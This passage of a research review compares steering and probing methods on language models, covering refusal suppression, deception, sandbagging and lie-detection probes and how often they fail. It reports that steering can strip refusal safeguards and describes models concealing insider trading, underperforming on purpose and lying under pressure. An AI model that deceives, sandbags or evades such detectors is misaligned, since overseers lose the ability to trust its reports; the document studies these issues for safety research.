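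Steering's lead on misalignment behaviours is also fragile because it may come from a single behaviour. Bas and Novak report that steering raised hallucination by over 60 points relative to prompting, but the average lead in this category is only 1.9 points. If the category contains ten behaviours and the 60 points refer to the same prompted model, then steering trails by almost 5 points on average on the other nine. Hallucination is also the behaviour for which a damaged response is most easily mistaken for a success, since an incoherent model will often write things that are untrue.

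Prompting is at a disadvantage on misalignment behaviours because developers train models not to deceive or manipulate. It scores 69.4 on these behaviours, against almost 90 on personas, perhaps because this training makes models resist such prompts. A steering vector can bypass some of that resistance. Steering therefore needs a lower score to match prompting on deception than on a pirate persona. The result still matters for misuse, because anyone with access to a model's activations can bring out unwanted behaviour with little effort.

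### Does the best steering method change with the concept?

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. They counted a response as a success if it contained the topic word. The best methods were usually the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens treats each token in the vocabulary as a concept, represented by the vector the model uses to score that token as a possible next token. The tuned lens adds a learned correction. These methods reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 before coherence dropped noticeably. SAEs, probes and difference in means did worse, even though the probes had detected every topic with 100% accuracy.

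Bhalla and colleagues then tried religious language, gendered language and French in two of the models. No interpretability method did consistently well, and prompting was generally better. They could not apply the logit lens to French, and to apply it to religion they had to choose ten tokens such as "Christ" and "holy".

The experiment shows that a method built around single tokens loses its advantage when a concept involves many of them. It doesn't clearly show that complex concepts are harder to steer, because the scoring favours the lens methods on simple topics. They push the model directly towards a word, and the test checks whether that word appears. The complex concepts are also not very abstract, since keyword searches measured success for religion and gender, and a language detector measured it for French.

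Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods on behaviours that matter for safety. They tried to suppress refusals of harmful requests, to reduce hallucination, and to reduce social bias. Suppressing refusals makes a model less safe, but it tests how easily an attacker could remove this safeguard. The methods differ both in how they find a direction and in what they do with it:

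- DIM uses the difference in means and removes the component along it from the activations at every layer.
- ACE uses the same kind of direction, but sets that component to its average in the negative examples instead of to zero.
- CAA computes the difference in means from multiple-choice prompts and adds it at one layer, only at the tokens after the user's instruction.
- PCA finds the direction along which the example activations vary most and adds it at one layer.
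- LAT finds the direction of greatest variation among differences between randomly paired examples, and adds such directions at several layers.

Siu and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect score each method closed, and how much the method changed the model's other behaviours, such as sycophancy, moral judgement and reasoning. The table gives the first figure divided by the second, so higher is better, and a negative value means the target behaviour moved the wrong way. Each cell lists Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen-2.5-7B second.

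| Method | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 7.91 / 9.68 | 0.33 / 1.20 | 4.19 / 2.15 |
| DIM | 6.70 / 4.62 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 5.61 / 6.88 |
| CAA | 0.90 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.24 | 4.26 / −0.05 |
| PCA | 0.54 / 0.20 | 1.76 / 0.58 | 2.13 / 5.31 |
| LAT | −0.29 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.92 | 1.42 / 8.37 |

In Llama, the best method is ACE for refusal, PCA for hallucination and DIM for bias, while LAT comes last on all three. In Qwen, ACE is best for refusal and hallucination, and LAT is best for bias. ACE has the highest average across the three behaviours in Qwen, 4.3, although it ranks fourth out of five on bias.

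Some of these differences might be noise, but part of the pattern recurs in other sizes of Qwen. LAT has the best ratio for bias in the versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and ACE has the best ratio for refusal and hallucination in the two larger ones. But a high ratio doesn't always mean a strong effect. Every method closed less than 20% of the gap on bias, and LAT's ratio is high there because its side effects were even smaller. Someone who mainly wants less bias and can tolerate side effects might choose a different method.

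Three of the five methods use a difference in means, yet on refusal in Llama their ratios range from 0.90 to 7.91. Much of the ranking must therefore come from the examples and from how each method applies its direction. Removing a direction suits refusal, where the aim is to eliminate a behaviour. Siu and colleagues consider several explanations for why other methods do better elsewhere, but say their data can't distinguish between them. They would expect a stable ranking across behaviours if any single explanation were correct, and they did not find one.

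This benchmark contains no formatting or simple topics, so it can't show whether safety-relevant concepts are harder than surface ones, but it does show that safety-relevant concepts differ greatly from one another. ACE and DIM closed more than half of the gap on refusal in Llama and Qwen. Hallucinations about facts missing from both the prompt and the training data hardly responded to steering in Gemma and Qwen, but CAA and PCA improved the score by about 50% in Llama. Refusal is the closest of these behaviours to a surface concept, since a few stock phrases identify most refusals, whereas recognising a hallucination requires checking the response against its context or the facts. The idea that abstract concepts are harder fits this comparison better than it fits Fan and colleagues' table, although three behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

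### Detecting 17 concepts with the same procedure

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), by the independent researcher James Henry, offers the broadest comparison for detection. It covers 17 concepts, from plurality and negation to deception, threat severity and exfiltration (moving data out of a system without permission). Henry compared difference in means with a linear probe (logistic regression) in six models. For each concept, both methods used the same layer and the same 400 training texts and 100 test texts.

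The mean AUROC was 0.998 for the probe and 0.965 for difference in means. This average gap of 0.033 poorly describes the 102 combinations of model and concept. In 54 of them, difference in means scored at least 0.99, and the probe scored only 0.002 higher on average. In the 22 where difference in means scored below 0.95, the probe averaged 0.119 higher. These 22 account for nearly four fifths of the total gap.

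The low scores are concentrated on four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. Henry also assigns every concept to a type, and each of these four belongs to a different one. For each type, the table includes the average depth at which a concept's difference-in-means direction stops turning from layer to layer, as a fraction of the model's depth. These averages are calculated from Henry's figures for 23 models.

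| Type | Concepts | Mean depth | Low scores for difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | moral valence, sentiment | 0.72 | – |
| Pragmatic | deception, formality, sarcasm, specificity | 0.73 | deception |
| Syntactic | negation, plurality | 0.77 | – |
| Epistemic | certainty, credibility | 0.82 | – |
| Semantic | agency, authorization | 0.83 | authorization |
| Safety | exfiltration, threat severity, urgency | 0.84 | threat severity |
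| Relational | causation, temporal order | 0.86 | causation |

Neither column separates surface concepts from abstract ones. Sarcasm requires inferring what a speaker means, but it is not among the four problem concepts. Negation, which a few words usually reveal, settles at a slightly greater depth than deception (0.81 against 0.78). Even an average over the three safety concepts would hide the fact that the difference-in-means method has trouble with only one of them. The depths are rough because Henry's procedure defines each concept's last region as ending at the final layer.

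The probe scored at or above its own average on threat severity, causation and authorization. The information is in the activations, and a weighted sum can read it, but the difference between the two average activations points in the wrong direction. These concepts are hard for difference in means but easy for the probe. The two methods had practically tied on the AxBench list, and someone relying on that tie might choose difference in means for threat severity because it needs no training.

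One possible reason is that difference in means needs more examples for some concepts. Henry estimated how many pairs of texts would give a stable direction in Gemma-2-2B, which was not among the six models. The concepts that needed the most pairs included deception, authorization and threat severity, at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 each, compared with the 250 he had. He extrapolated these numbers from a fitted curve, and other models need far fewer pairs. But the overlap with the list of failures suggests that a small training set may make difference in means perform worse on these concepts in particular.

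### How far can these detection scores be trusted?

The probe's scores are too close to perfect to show which concepts are harder to detect. It reached an AUROC of exactly 1 in 67% of the combinations. With 400 training texts and more than 2,000 numbers per activation, it can also fit the training data perfectly. Harder test texts might reveal differences in how well it detects negation and sarcasm.

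Fourteen language models from five companies wrote all the texts as pairs of passages on the same topic, one with the concept and one without. Henry kept a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the label. Matching the topics prevents a detector from relying on genre, which it can do in AxBench. But agreement among language models doesn't guarantee that the labels mean what people think they mean. About 72% of pairs in the exfiltration data originally had reversed labels, so Henry had to correct them and repeat the analysis.

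Human raters later checked a sample of 180 pairs. They judged at least 76% of the pairs valid for 14 of the concepts, about 63% for deception and causation, and fewer still for moral valence. In the invalid pairs, the negative passage usually expressed the opposite of the concept when it should have been neutral. A detector trained on such pairs learns, for example, to distinguish honesty from deception, and may be unreliable on ordinary text that is neither.

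Deception is the only concept on which both methods did worse than usual. Difference in means scored 0.880 and the probe 0.976, and the probe fell short of a perfect score in all six models. Henry suspects faulty labels, since a probe with so many adjustable weights should be able to separate the classes if they really differ. The fault that the raters found can't fully explain the lower scores, because opposites are easy to separate and the probe had no trouble with causation, which has the same fault to about the same degree. Either the deception pairs contain other errors, or deception is somewhat harder to read at the last token of a passage than the other 16 concepts.

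### Which kind of abstractness makes a difference?

Concepts higher in a hierarchy aren't consistently harder to steer. Fan and colleagues put personas at the top of their hierarchy, while Bas and Novak put pirates and vegans just above formatting. In both studies, some concepts in the middle steered best, but the two hierarchies have different concepts there.

A trained probe also seems able to detect concepts that aren't tied to particular words without much trouble. Henry's probe detected causation and sarcasm, which have no fixed vocabulary, about as well as plurality. The evidence on steering is weaker, because Bhalla and colleagues measured their complex concepts with word lists, and Fan and colleagues' upper levels mix tones and personas with topics that a few words would identify.

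The most likely source of real difficulty is the need to infer what a speaker knows or intends. Deception had the lowest detection scores in Henry's comparison, and in Bas and Novak's, steering worked less well for misalignment behaviours than for personality traits. But faulty labels might explain the deception scores. Prompting also worked less well for misalignment behaviours, which suggests that the model's training or the judge was partly responsible for the steering result.

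Even Henry's deception scores are for passages that a model reads. A detector that recognises misleading framing in someone else's text may not respond when the model itself says something it has reason to think is false. Testing this requires examples of dishonesty by the model, and researchers disagree about what should count as one.

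## What makes a method work on one concept and fail on another?

Since abstractness predicts so little, researchers have looked for properties of a concept that they can measure in the model's activations. The main candidates are how closely the directions from separate examples align, how much tuning the concept's direction needs, and whether one direction can represent the concept at all. These properties moderately predict how well difference in means will steer towards a concept, but are much worse at predicting whether another method would do better.

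### Do separate examples point the same way?

Difference in means can start from matched pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. Each pair gives a difference vector, and the average of these vectors is the steering direction. How well the average represents the pairs depends on how closely they agree. The usual measure of agreement between two vectors is their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

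where |*u*| is the length of *u*. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here is an invented example with two numbers per activation and two pairs per concept:

| Concept | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Average | Cosine of pairs 1 and 2 with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| B | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.86 and −0.32 |

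The average is close to the shift required for either pair for concept A, but for concept B, steering along the average moves the second text slightly away from the position that would express the concept.

Steering often pushes the model in the wrong direction. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of questions. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as accepting new goals. They added the difference in means at seven strengths and measured how much this shifted the model towards that answer. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

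The datasets on which steering worked well in Llama-2-7B were mostly the ones on which it worked well in Qwen-1.5-14B (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same questions, so the correlation could come from the behaviour being steered or from the way the questions present it. Presentation clearly mattered, because steering worked better on some datasets when the target answer was labelled A and on others when it was labelled B, although the training data contained both equally often.

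In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined activations to find out why steering works better on some datasets than others. They used 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B and computed each steering direction by averaging the activation differences between 250 pairs of prompts. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In datasets where the individual differences had a high cosine similarity with their average, steering had a larger effect and went the wrong way on fewer questions.

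A second measure worked too. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two class averages and calculated

*d*′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2),

the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread around them. Behaviours with a higher *d*′ were easier to steer. If the activations follow bell curves with equal spread, a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a *d*′ of 2 to 0.92. So *d*′ is essentially the detection score of difference in means in another unit, and the finding is that this method steers best towards the behaviours it also detects well.

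Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, for example with or without instructions and worked examples. The resulting directions for one behaviour were sometimes almost unrelated, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others, so an unlucky choice of prompt doesn't explain most of the failures. These results come from one model, one layer and a single answer token, and may not carry over to longer responses.

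### Why did vector separation predict nothing?

Bas and Novak's findings seem to contradict these results. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples did not correlate with how strongly steered responses showed the behaviour (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). They conclude that easily computed vector statistics do not predict how well steering works.

However, their measure is the size of the difference between the two averages, which does not show whether the pairs agree. If every vector for concept B in the example above were ten times as long, the average would have a length of 14, compared with 3 for concept A, but the cosines would not change and the second text would still move the wrong way. Size also ignores the spread within each class, which *d*′ takes into account.

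In the same paper, Bas and Novak also found that as they added training examples, the difference between the averages shrank but steering improved. This suggests that the size of the difference is the wrong thing to measure. With few examples, chance variation makes the averages look further apart than they are.

They also describe the measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the training examples express the trait. Neither version measures agreement in direction, so the null result doesn't count against Braun and colleagues. It does show that measuring a steering vector's length can't replace checking its consistency.

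### Is the concept hard, or is the layer wrong?

All the experiments so far in this section used one layer per model. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this makes many concepts look harder than they are. They think a single good direction often exists but works only at a layer and strength specific to the concept, which can take a long search to find.

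They tested 20 concepts, including hedging, sycophancy, evil and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, one asking for the behaviour and one against it. The model under study answered 100 questions under both instructions in each pair, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. They scored each steered response by averaging two ratings from 0 to 100, one for the concept and one for coherence.

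An automatic search then tried 50 combinations of layer and strength, taking 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of the best score it eventually found. Robertson and colleagues shortened the search by first measuring how well the 500 differences agree at each layer, using activations at the last token of the prompt. When they searched only the 15 layers with the best agreement, 8.2 trials were enough. The final score hardly changed on average, but it dropped noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by almost 11 points in the worst case. So agreement helps to choose a layer as well as to predict which concepts will steer well.

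Testing every concept at the same layer can make some look harder to steer than they are. Suppose steering for hedging scores 90 at layer 30 and 60 at layer 40, while steering for humour scores 60 at layer 30 and 90 at layer 40. Humour would look hard to steer in a benchmark that uses only layer 30, and hedging would in one that uses only layer 40. A fixed layer can also favour one method over others. For example, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses one layer per model, chosen partly because trained SAEs were available there.

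How much this matters depends on the model. In Llama, the best layer ranged from 5 for a professional tone to 45 for references to charts and diagrams. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layers for 16 of the 20 concepts were between 28 and 34, so a single layer around 30 might serve most of them. That is closer to the result of Tan and colleagues, who tried every layer and found the best one "remarkably consistent" across datasets. Knowing the best layer for each concept also doesn't show how much worse a shared layer would be, since scores may drop only slowly on either side of the best layer.

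The choice of layer may matter less for detection. Sadeghi and Becker compared ten depths in each of their three models. The layer they had chosen in advance had a mean AUROC across three concepts within 0.004 of the best layer's.

### Granularity

Some concepts took long to tune even with the shorter list of layers. Robertson and colleagues explain this with a measure they call granularity:

granularity = average cosine between differences from the same question / average cosine between all differences

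Two questions and two pairs of instructions give four difference vectors. If both vectors for the first question point east and both for the second point north, agreement within each question is perfect. Two of the six possible pairings have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of 0, so overall agreement is 1/3 and granularity is 3. A single direction is then a compromise between the two questions' directions. If all four vectors point the same way, granularity is 1.

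Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, higher granularity went with a longer search (r = 0.44) and a lower best score (r = −0.46). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Part of the correlation with the best score comes from differences between models, since Gemma 3 27B has both the lowest average granularity and the highest scores. When calculated separately for each model from the published values, that correlation is −0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, −0.46 in Llama and only −0.17 in Gemma 3 27B.

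A low granularity can also be misleading. Suppose the direction depends on the instructions, so that the first pair of instructions gives east for both questions and the second gives north. The vectors disagree just as much as before, but granularity is now 0 because the two vectors for each question are at right angles. This may have happened with hallucination, which has the lowest granularity of all 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Two of its five pairs of instructions gave directions that were poorly aligned with the other three.

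Granularity only loosely matches how specific a concept is. Robertson and colleagues say that high-granularity concepts tend to be specific and low-granularity ones abstract, which would make abstract concepts easier to steer. But a tendency to mention encryption and blockchain, which a few words would identify, has one of the lowest granularity values in every model, while evil has one of the five highest in two of them.

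### A workflow for hard concepts

Robertson and colleagues turned these measurements into a workflow called GRACE (Granularity- and Representation-Aware Concept Engineering). It begins by restricting the search to layers with good agreement, and then checks for three faults that can be repaired:

- A few very long difference vectors may dominate the average. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging prevents this. In the example of concept B, it would raise the cosine with the second pair from −0.32 to 0.35, at the cost of lowering the first from 0.86 to 0.35. The largest gain in practice was 6.5 points, for the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 3 27B.
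- Some pairs of instructions may disagree with the others. Dropping them improved steering towards hallucination by 3.2 points in Gemma 2 2B.
- The layers with good agreement at the end of the prompt may differ from those with good agreement in the response. The search then has to include both sets.

The workflow does not fix high granularity itself. Robertson and colleagues tried giving some instructions more weight or dropping the least consistent one, but neither helped. They suggest using several directions and choosing among them based on the input.

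Even when a fault can be repaired, the geometry doesn't always show whether the repair will help. Hallucination had outlying instructions in Gemma 3 27B too, but dropping them there lowered the score by 1.3 points. GRACE therefore tests the repair with ten steering runs before it drops anything.

### Concepts that have more than two values

Deception is often treated as either present or absent, but the day of the week has seven possible values. Earlier research has found that models represent the days as points arranged roughly in a circle. The average of all seven points is near the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day, and no straight line passes through them all.

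Appapogu and colleagues built MAxBench to compare ways of representing such concepts. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, and ten methods that assume one of five shapes:

- a single direction;
- a collection of directions, here the decoder vectors of several SAE features;
- an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region that need not pass through the origin;
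- one cluster out of a mixture that covers all activations;
- a curve through the averages of the individual values.

To test a shape, they draw random points from it and move the model's activation towards each point while the model answers a general request. A judge rates concept, fluency and relevance as in AxBench. A fourth score, diversity, is high if the responses mention many different animals, for example, and low if they all mention dogs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, from 0 to 2. The table gives the averages over the concepts for two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5. It leaves out the curve, which needs values in a natural order:

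| Shape | Method | Gemma (1B) | Gemma (27B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Single direction | ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Collection of directions | SAE features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Affine subspace | Five methods (range) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Cluster | Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
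| – | Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Affine subspaces beat single directions in all four models. The offset, which places the subspace at the average activation of texts about the concept, helped most, and the same methods did clearly worse without it. Scores were about the same whether the subspace had one dimension or sixteen, so the advantage of affine subspaces does not show that these concepts need several dimensions.

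The test also puts single directions at a disadvantage. Steering normally adds a direction to the activation, but this test moves the activation towards a point on a line through the origin. Appapogu and colleagues chose this method because adding the direction limited the responses to a few animals or countries. That is a weakness if the aim is variety, but someone who wants a model to stop deceiving users doesn't need variety.

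The method that follows the curve was tested on days of the week. In Gemma 3 27B it scored 1.93, ahead of prompting at 1.87 and the best affine subspace at 1.84. In Llama, all five affine methods beat it, and in Qwen it was practically level with the best of them. So even for the concept with the best-known curved structure, following the curve gives only a small advantage, and not in every model. The benchmark's six concepts are all categories of words or dates, so it can't show what shape honesty or intent has.

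### When does the best detector steer badly?

The spread of activations within each class is a clearer guide to which method will work, at least for detection. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) without a concept and (1, 1) with it. Within both classes, the first number varies widely for unrelated reasons (standard deviation 5) and the second varies very little (0.5). Difference in means weights the two numbers equally, so variation in the first obscures most of the difference between the classes, and the AUROC is only 0.61. A detector that relies almost entirely on the second number reaches 0.92.

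Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions makes this correction gradually:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within the classes, and *I* is the identity matrix. A very large λ leaves Δμ unchanged, and a smaller λ makes the correction stronger. For truthfulness and sentiment, the plain difference in means had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89, and the best setting raised it to between 0.96 and 0.98.

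This kind of spread could explain why difference in means did so badly on threat severity and causation in Henry's comparison, even though a trained probe detected both almost perfectly. To test this, someone could measure the spread for all 17 concepts and compare it with the probe's lead over difference in means.

The invented example also shows why the correction can make steering worse. The corrected direction is almost vertical, while the concept shifts activations diagonally. If the behaviour responds only to movement along the diagonal, a push along the corrected direction has about 71% of the effect of an equally long push along the diagonal. Sadeghi and Becker found that this assumption correctly predicted which part of the family steers best for both concepts in all three models.

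The researchers compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means (99–111%), and a direction between the two was 27–56% stronger than the difference in means. This contrast between the concepts came largely from the texts, because the researchers had computed the sentiment directions from reviews and tested steering on different prompts. When they matched the texts, the in-between direction lost its advantage in Llama and Gemma and kept only part of it in Qwen.

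### Can these properties predict which method wins?

Most of the evidence on agreement and granularity comes from variants of one method, difference in means. This evidence can show that the method does badly on a concept, but another method may do just as badly. A property can predict which of two methods will do better only if it is related to the gap in their performance on the same concepts.

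Robertson and colleagues scored prompting and steering in the same way on Gemma 3 27B, so their results allow a rough test. The best steering setting beat the average of five prompts on 10 of the 20 concepts. It beat the best of the five prompts on only three (sycophancy, humour and a habit of including numbers), each time by less than a point. The second comparison is fairer because the steering score is also the best of many attempts.

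They say steering still does worse than prompting on concepts with high granularity, but their published scores support this only weakly. The correlation between granularity and steering's lead over the average prompt is −0.25, and for its lead over the best prompt it is −0.37. With 20 concepts, neither is clearly different from zero. The habit of including numbers has the second-highest granularity in this model, yet it is one of the three concepts where steering beat prompting.

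The same data show which of three ways of averaging the difference vectors worked best for each concept: the plain average, the average of vectors scaled to length 1, or the average without outlying instructions. If the concept determined which worked best, the same one should win in different models. That happened in all three models for only 2 of the 20 concepts, encryption and seafaring, about as many as expected by chance. Many of the margins are small, so chance probably decided some of the winners.

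In MAxBench, too, the model often matters more than the concept. Prompting was far behind the affine methods in the smallest model and ahead of them in the other three. The concept may also matter, since in Qwen the cluster method was slightly ahead of the affine methods on average but behind all of them on days of the week.

Low agreement between examples may also have a cause other than the methods. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours are hard to steer because the model represents each one as several separate behaviours. If so, averaging over the examples already mixes different concepts, and a researcher would have to split the label into those concepts before comparing methods.

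## Is honesty one concept or several?

Researchers have begun to split "honesty" into parts. A detector that recognises one kind of dishonesty almost perfectly can do worse than guessing on another, so an average can mislead even when it covers only one named concept.

### False statements, lies and intentions to mislead

Whether a statement is false doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, it makes a false statement but doesn't lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model lies if it answers "Canberra" to a neutral question but "Sydney" when instructed to trick the user. To intend to mislead is to try to give somebody a false belief, and a speaker can do that with a true statement too. For example, if a customer asks whether a used car has been in a crash, a sales assistant that knows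 it has might reply only that the car passed its inspection last month.

| What the model says | False? | Believed false? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital", having learned it wrongly | yes | no | no |
| "Sydney is the capital", after an instruction to trick the user | yes | yes | yes |
| "The car passed its inspection" | no | no | yes |
| "I buried the gold", as a pirate in a story the user requested | yes | yes | no |

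Papers about deception address different columns of this table. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. They note that, in everyday use, a lie usually also requires an intention to deceive.

The middle column is the hardest to fill in because nobody can observe a belief directly. Researchers usually ask the model the same question without any pressure to lie and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If this goes wrong, they label an honest mistake as a lie.

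### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) aimed at the intention in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on their method, which is known as an instruction-pair probe. It works as follows:

1. Take a few hundred simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
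2. Insert each statement into a conversation as the model's own reply. Do this once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. What remains may be only "The blue whale is the", which is neither true nor false yet.
4. Train a linear probe to tell which of the two instructions the model had received.
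5. To test a new reply, average over its tokens.

The reply has the same words in both versions, so the probe can only use the changes that the instruction causes in the activations. It learns to recognise when a model has been instructed to deceive, from training data that contains no completed lies.

Early results were strong, with AUROC above 0.96 on insider trading, where a model conceals that it has traded on inside information, and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Insider trading was a demanding test because the training examples all came with instructions, while the model's deception in this test was "spontaneous", the term used in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026).

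Another early figure, that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones, has held up less well. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens even though the probe scores a reply by the average across its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing dataset. The AUROC figures don't depend on a threshold, so this error can't explain them.

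### One mean over ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets of replies that Gemma-2-9B wrote itself. Half of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie. Five of the ten show the range of results:

| Dataset | What the dishonest replies do | Standard probe | Best of 16 specialised probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | lie under pressure about well-known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
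| Sandbagging | underperform on tests of ability | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down | stick to such a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | spread disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | try to convince the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| **Mean of all ten** | | **0.689** | **0.797** |

The probe is nearly perfect on the convincing game and useless on sandbagging, where it had succeeded earlier, so its mean of 0.689 makes it look like a mediocre detector overall. On known facts it does worse than guessing, because it usually ranks an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie.

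One example suggests why. The model has to act as a spokesperson who protects Boeing's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe flags truthful answers when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, like the pirate's line in the first table.

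Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes on other pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs each target one type of deception. The pair for concealment, for instance, contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding it. Another 34 only rephrase the general contrast between honest and dishonest. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of statements explained 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. The researchers conclude that these probes detect intent rather than subject matter. However, the percentages also depend on how different the alternatives were, and the researchers tried only three layers.

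A single improved probe raised the mean from 0.689 to 0.721. It was selected on small samples from three of the datasets. One of these, the convincing game, left almost no room for improvement, so a different single probe might do even better.

### Is 0.797 within reach?

The mean of 0.797 uses the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues chose that probe after running all 16 on the labelled test data. Someone monitoring a model has no such labels, so they could not choose a probe this way.

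The highest of many scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70 on some dataset, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest score will be about 0.77 on average, even though the probes are equally good.

Luck explains only part of the gain here. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The ranking was much less stable on the doubling-down dataset, where the rank correlation between the halves was 0.20, so the large gain on that dataset is less certain.

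The gain is also uneven across settings, with known facts, doubling down and sandbagging together accounting for almost 60% of the total improvement over the standard probe. Knowing the type of deception would help a lot in these three settings but not at all in the convincing game.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether one can choose the right probe in advance. For each of the 16 types, they prompted a model either to deceive in that way or not to, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. It was among the three best for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance. So knowing the type usually helps, but for half the types at least three other probes did better than the matching one. The model was also instructed to lie, as in the training data, so the test doesn't show that these results would hold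 for a model that lies without being told to.

Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on 31 models and found no overall benefit. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly. The median fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. This small change again hides larger ones in individual models. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B.

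Gemma's activations contain information that separates the honest replies from the dishonest ones, but the direction learned from instruction pairs doesn't transfer to all ten datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. However, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can exploit any incidental difference between its honest and dishonest replies, so these scores show that the two groups differ, but not necessarily in honesty.

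### Liars' Bench, type by type

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on different types of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 honest and dishonest replies that four open models wrote themselves, divided into seven datasets. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, instruction-pair probes were near chance on most of these datasets.

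Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, extended the comparison to more kinds of probe and training data. The table shows their AUROC for a linear probe in Mistral-Small-24B. They trained it on standard examples and on chats with outright fabrications, and read the activations at two depths. The last column is for a probe that was trained on the same type of lie it was tested on, and that reads the activations just after a follow-up question about whether the model's reply was deceptive.

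| Type of lie | What the model does | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | contradicts its usual description of itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | denies knowing the user's gender, which it learned in finetuning | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong choice | gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |
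| **Mean** | | **0.49** | **0.46** | **0.92–0.94** |

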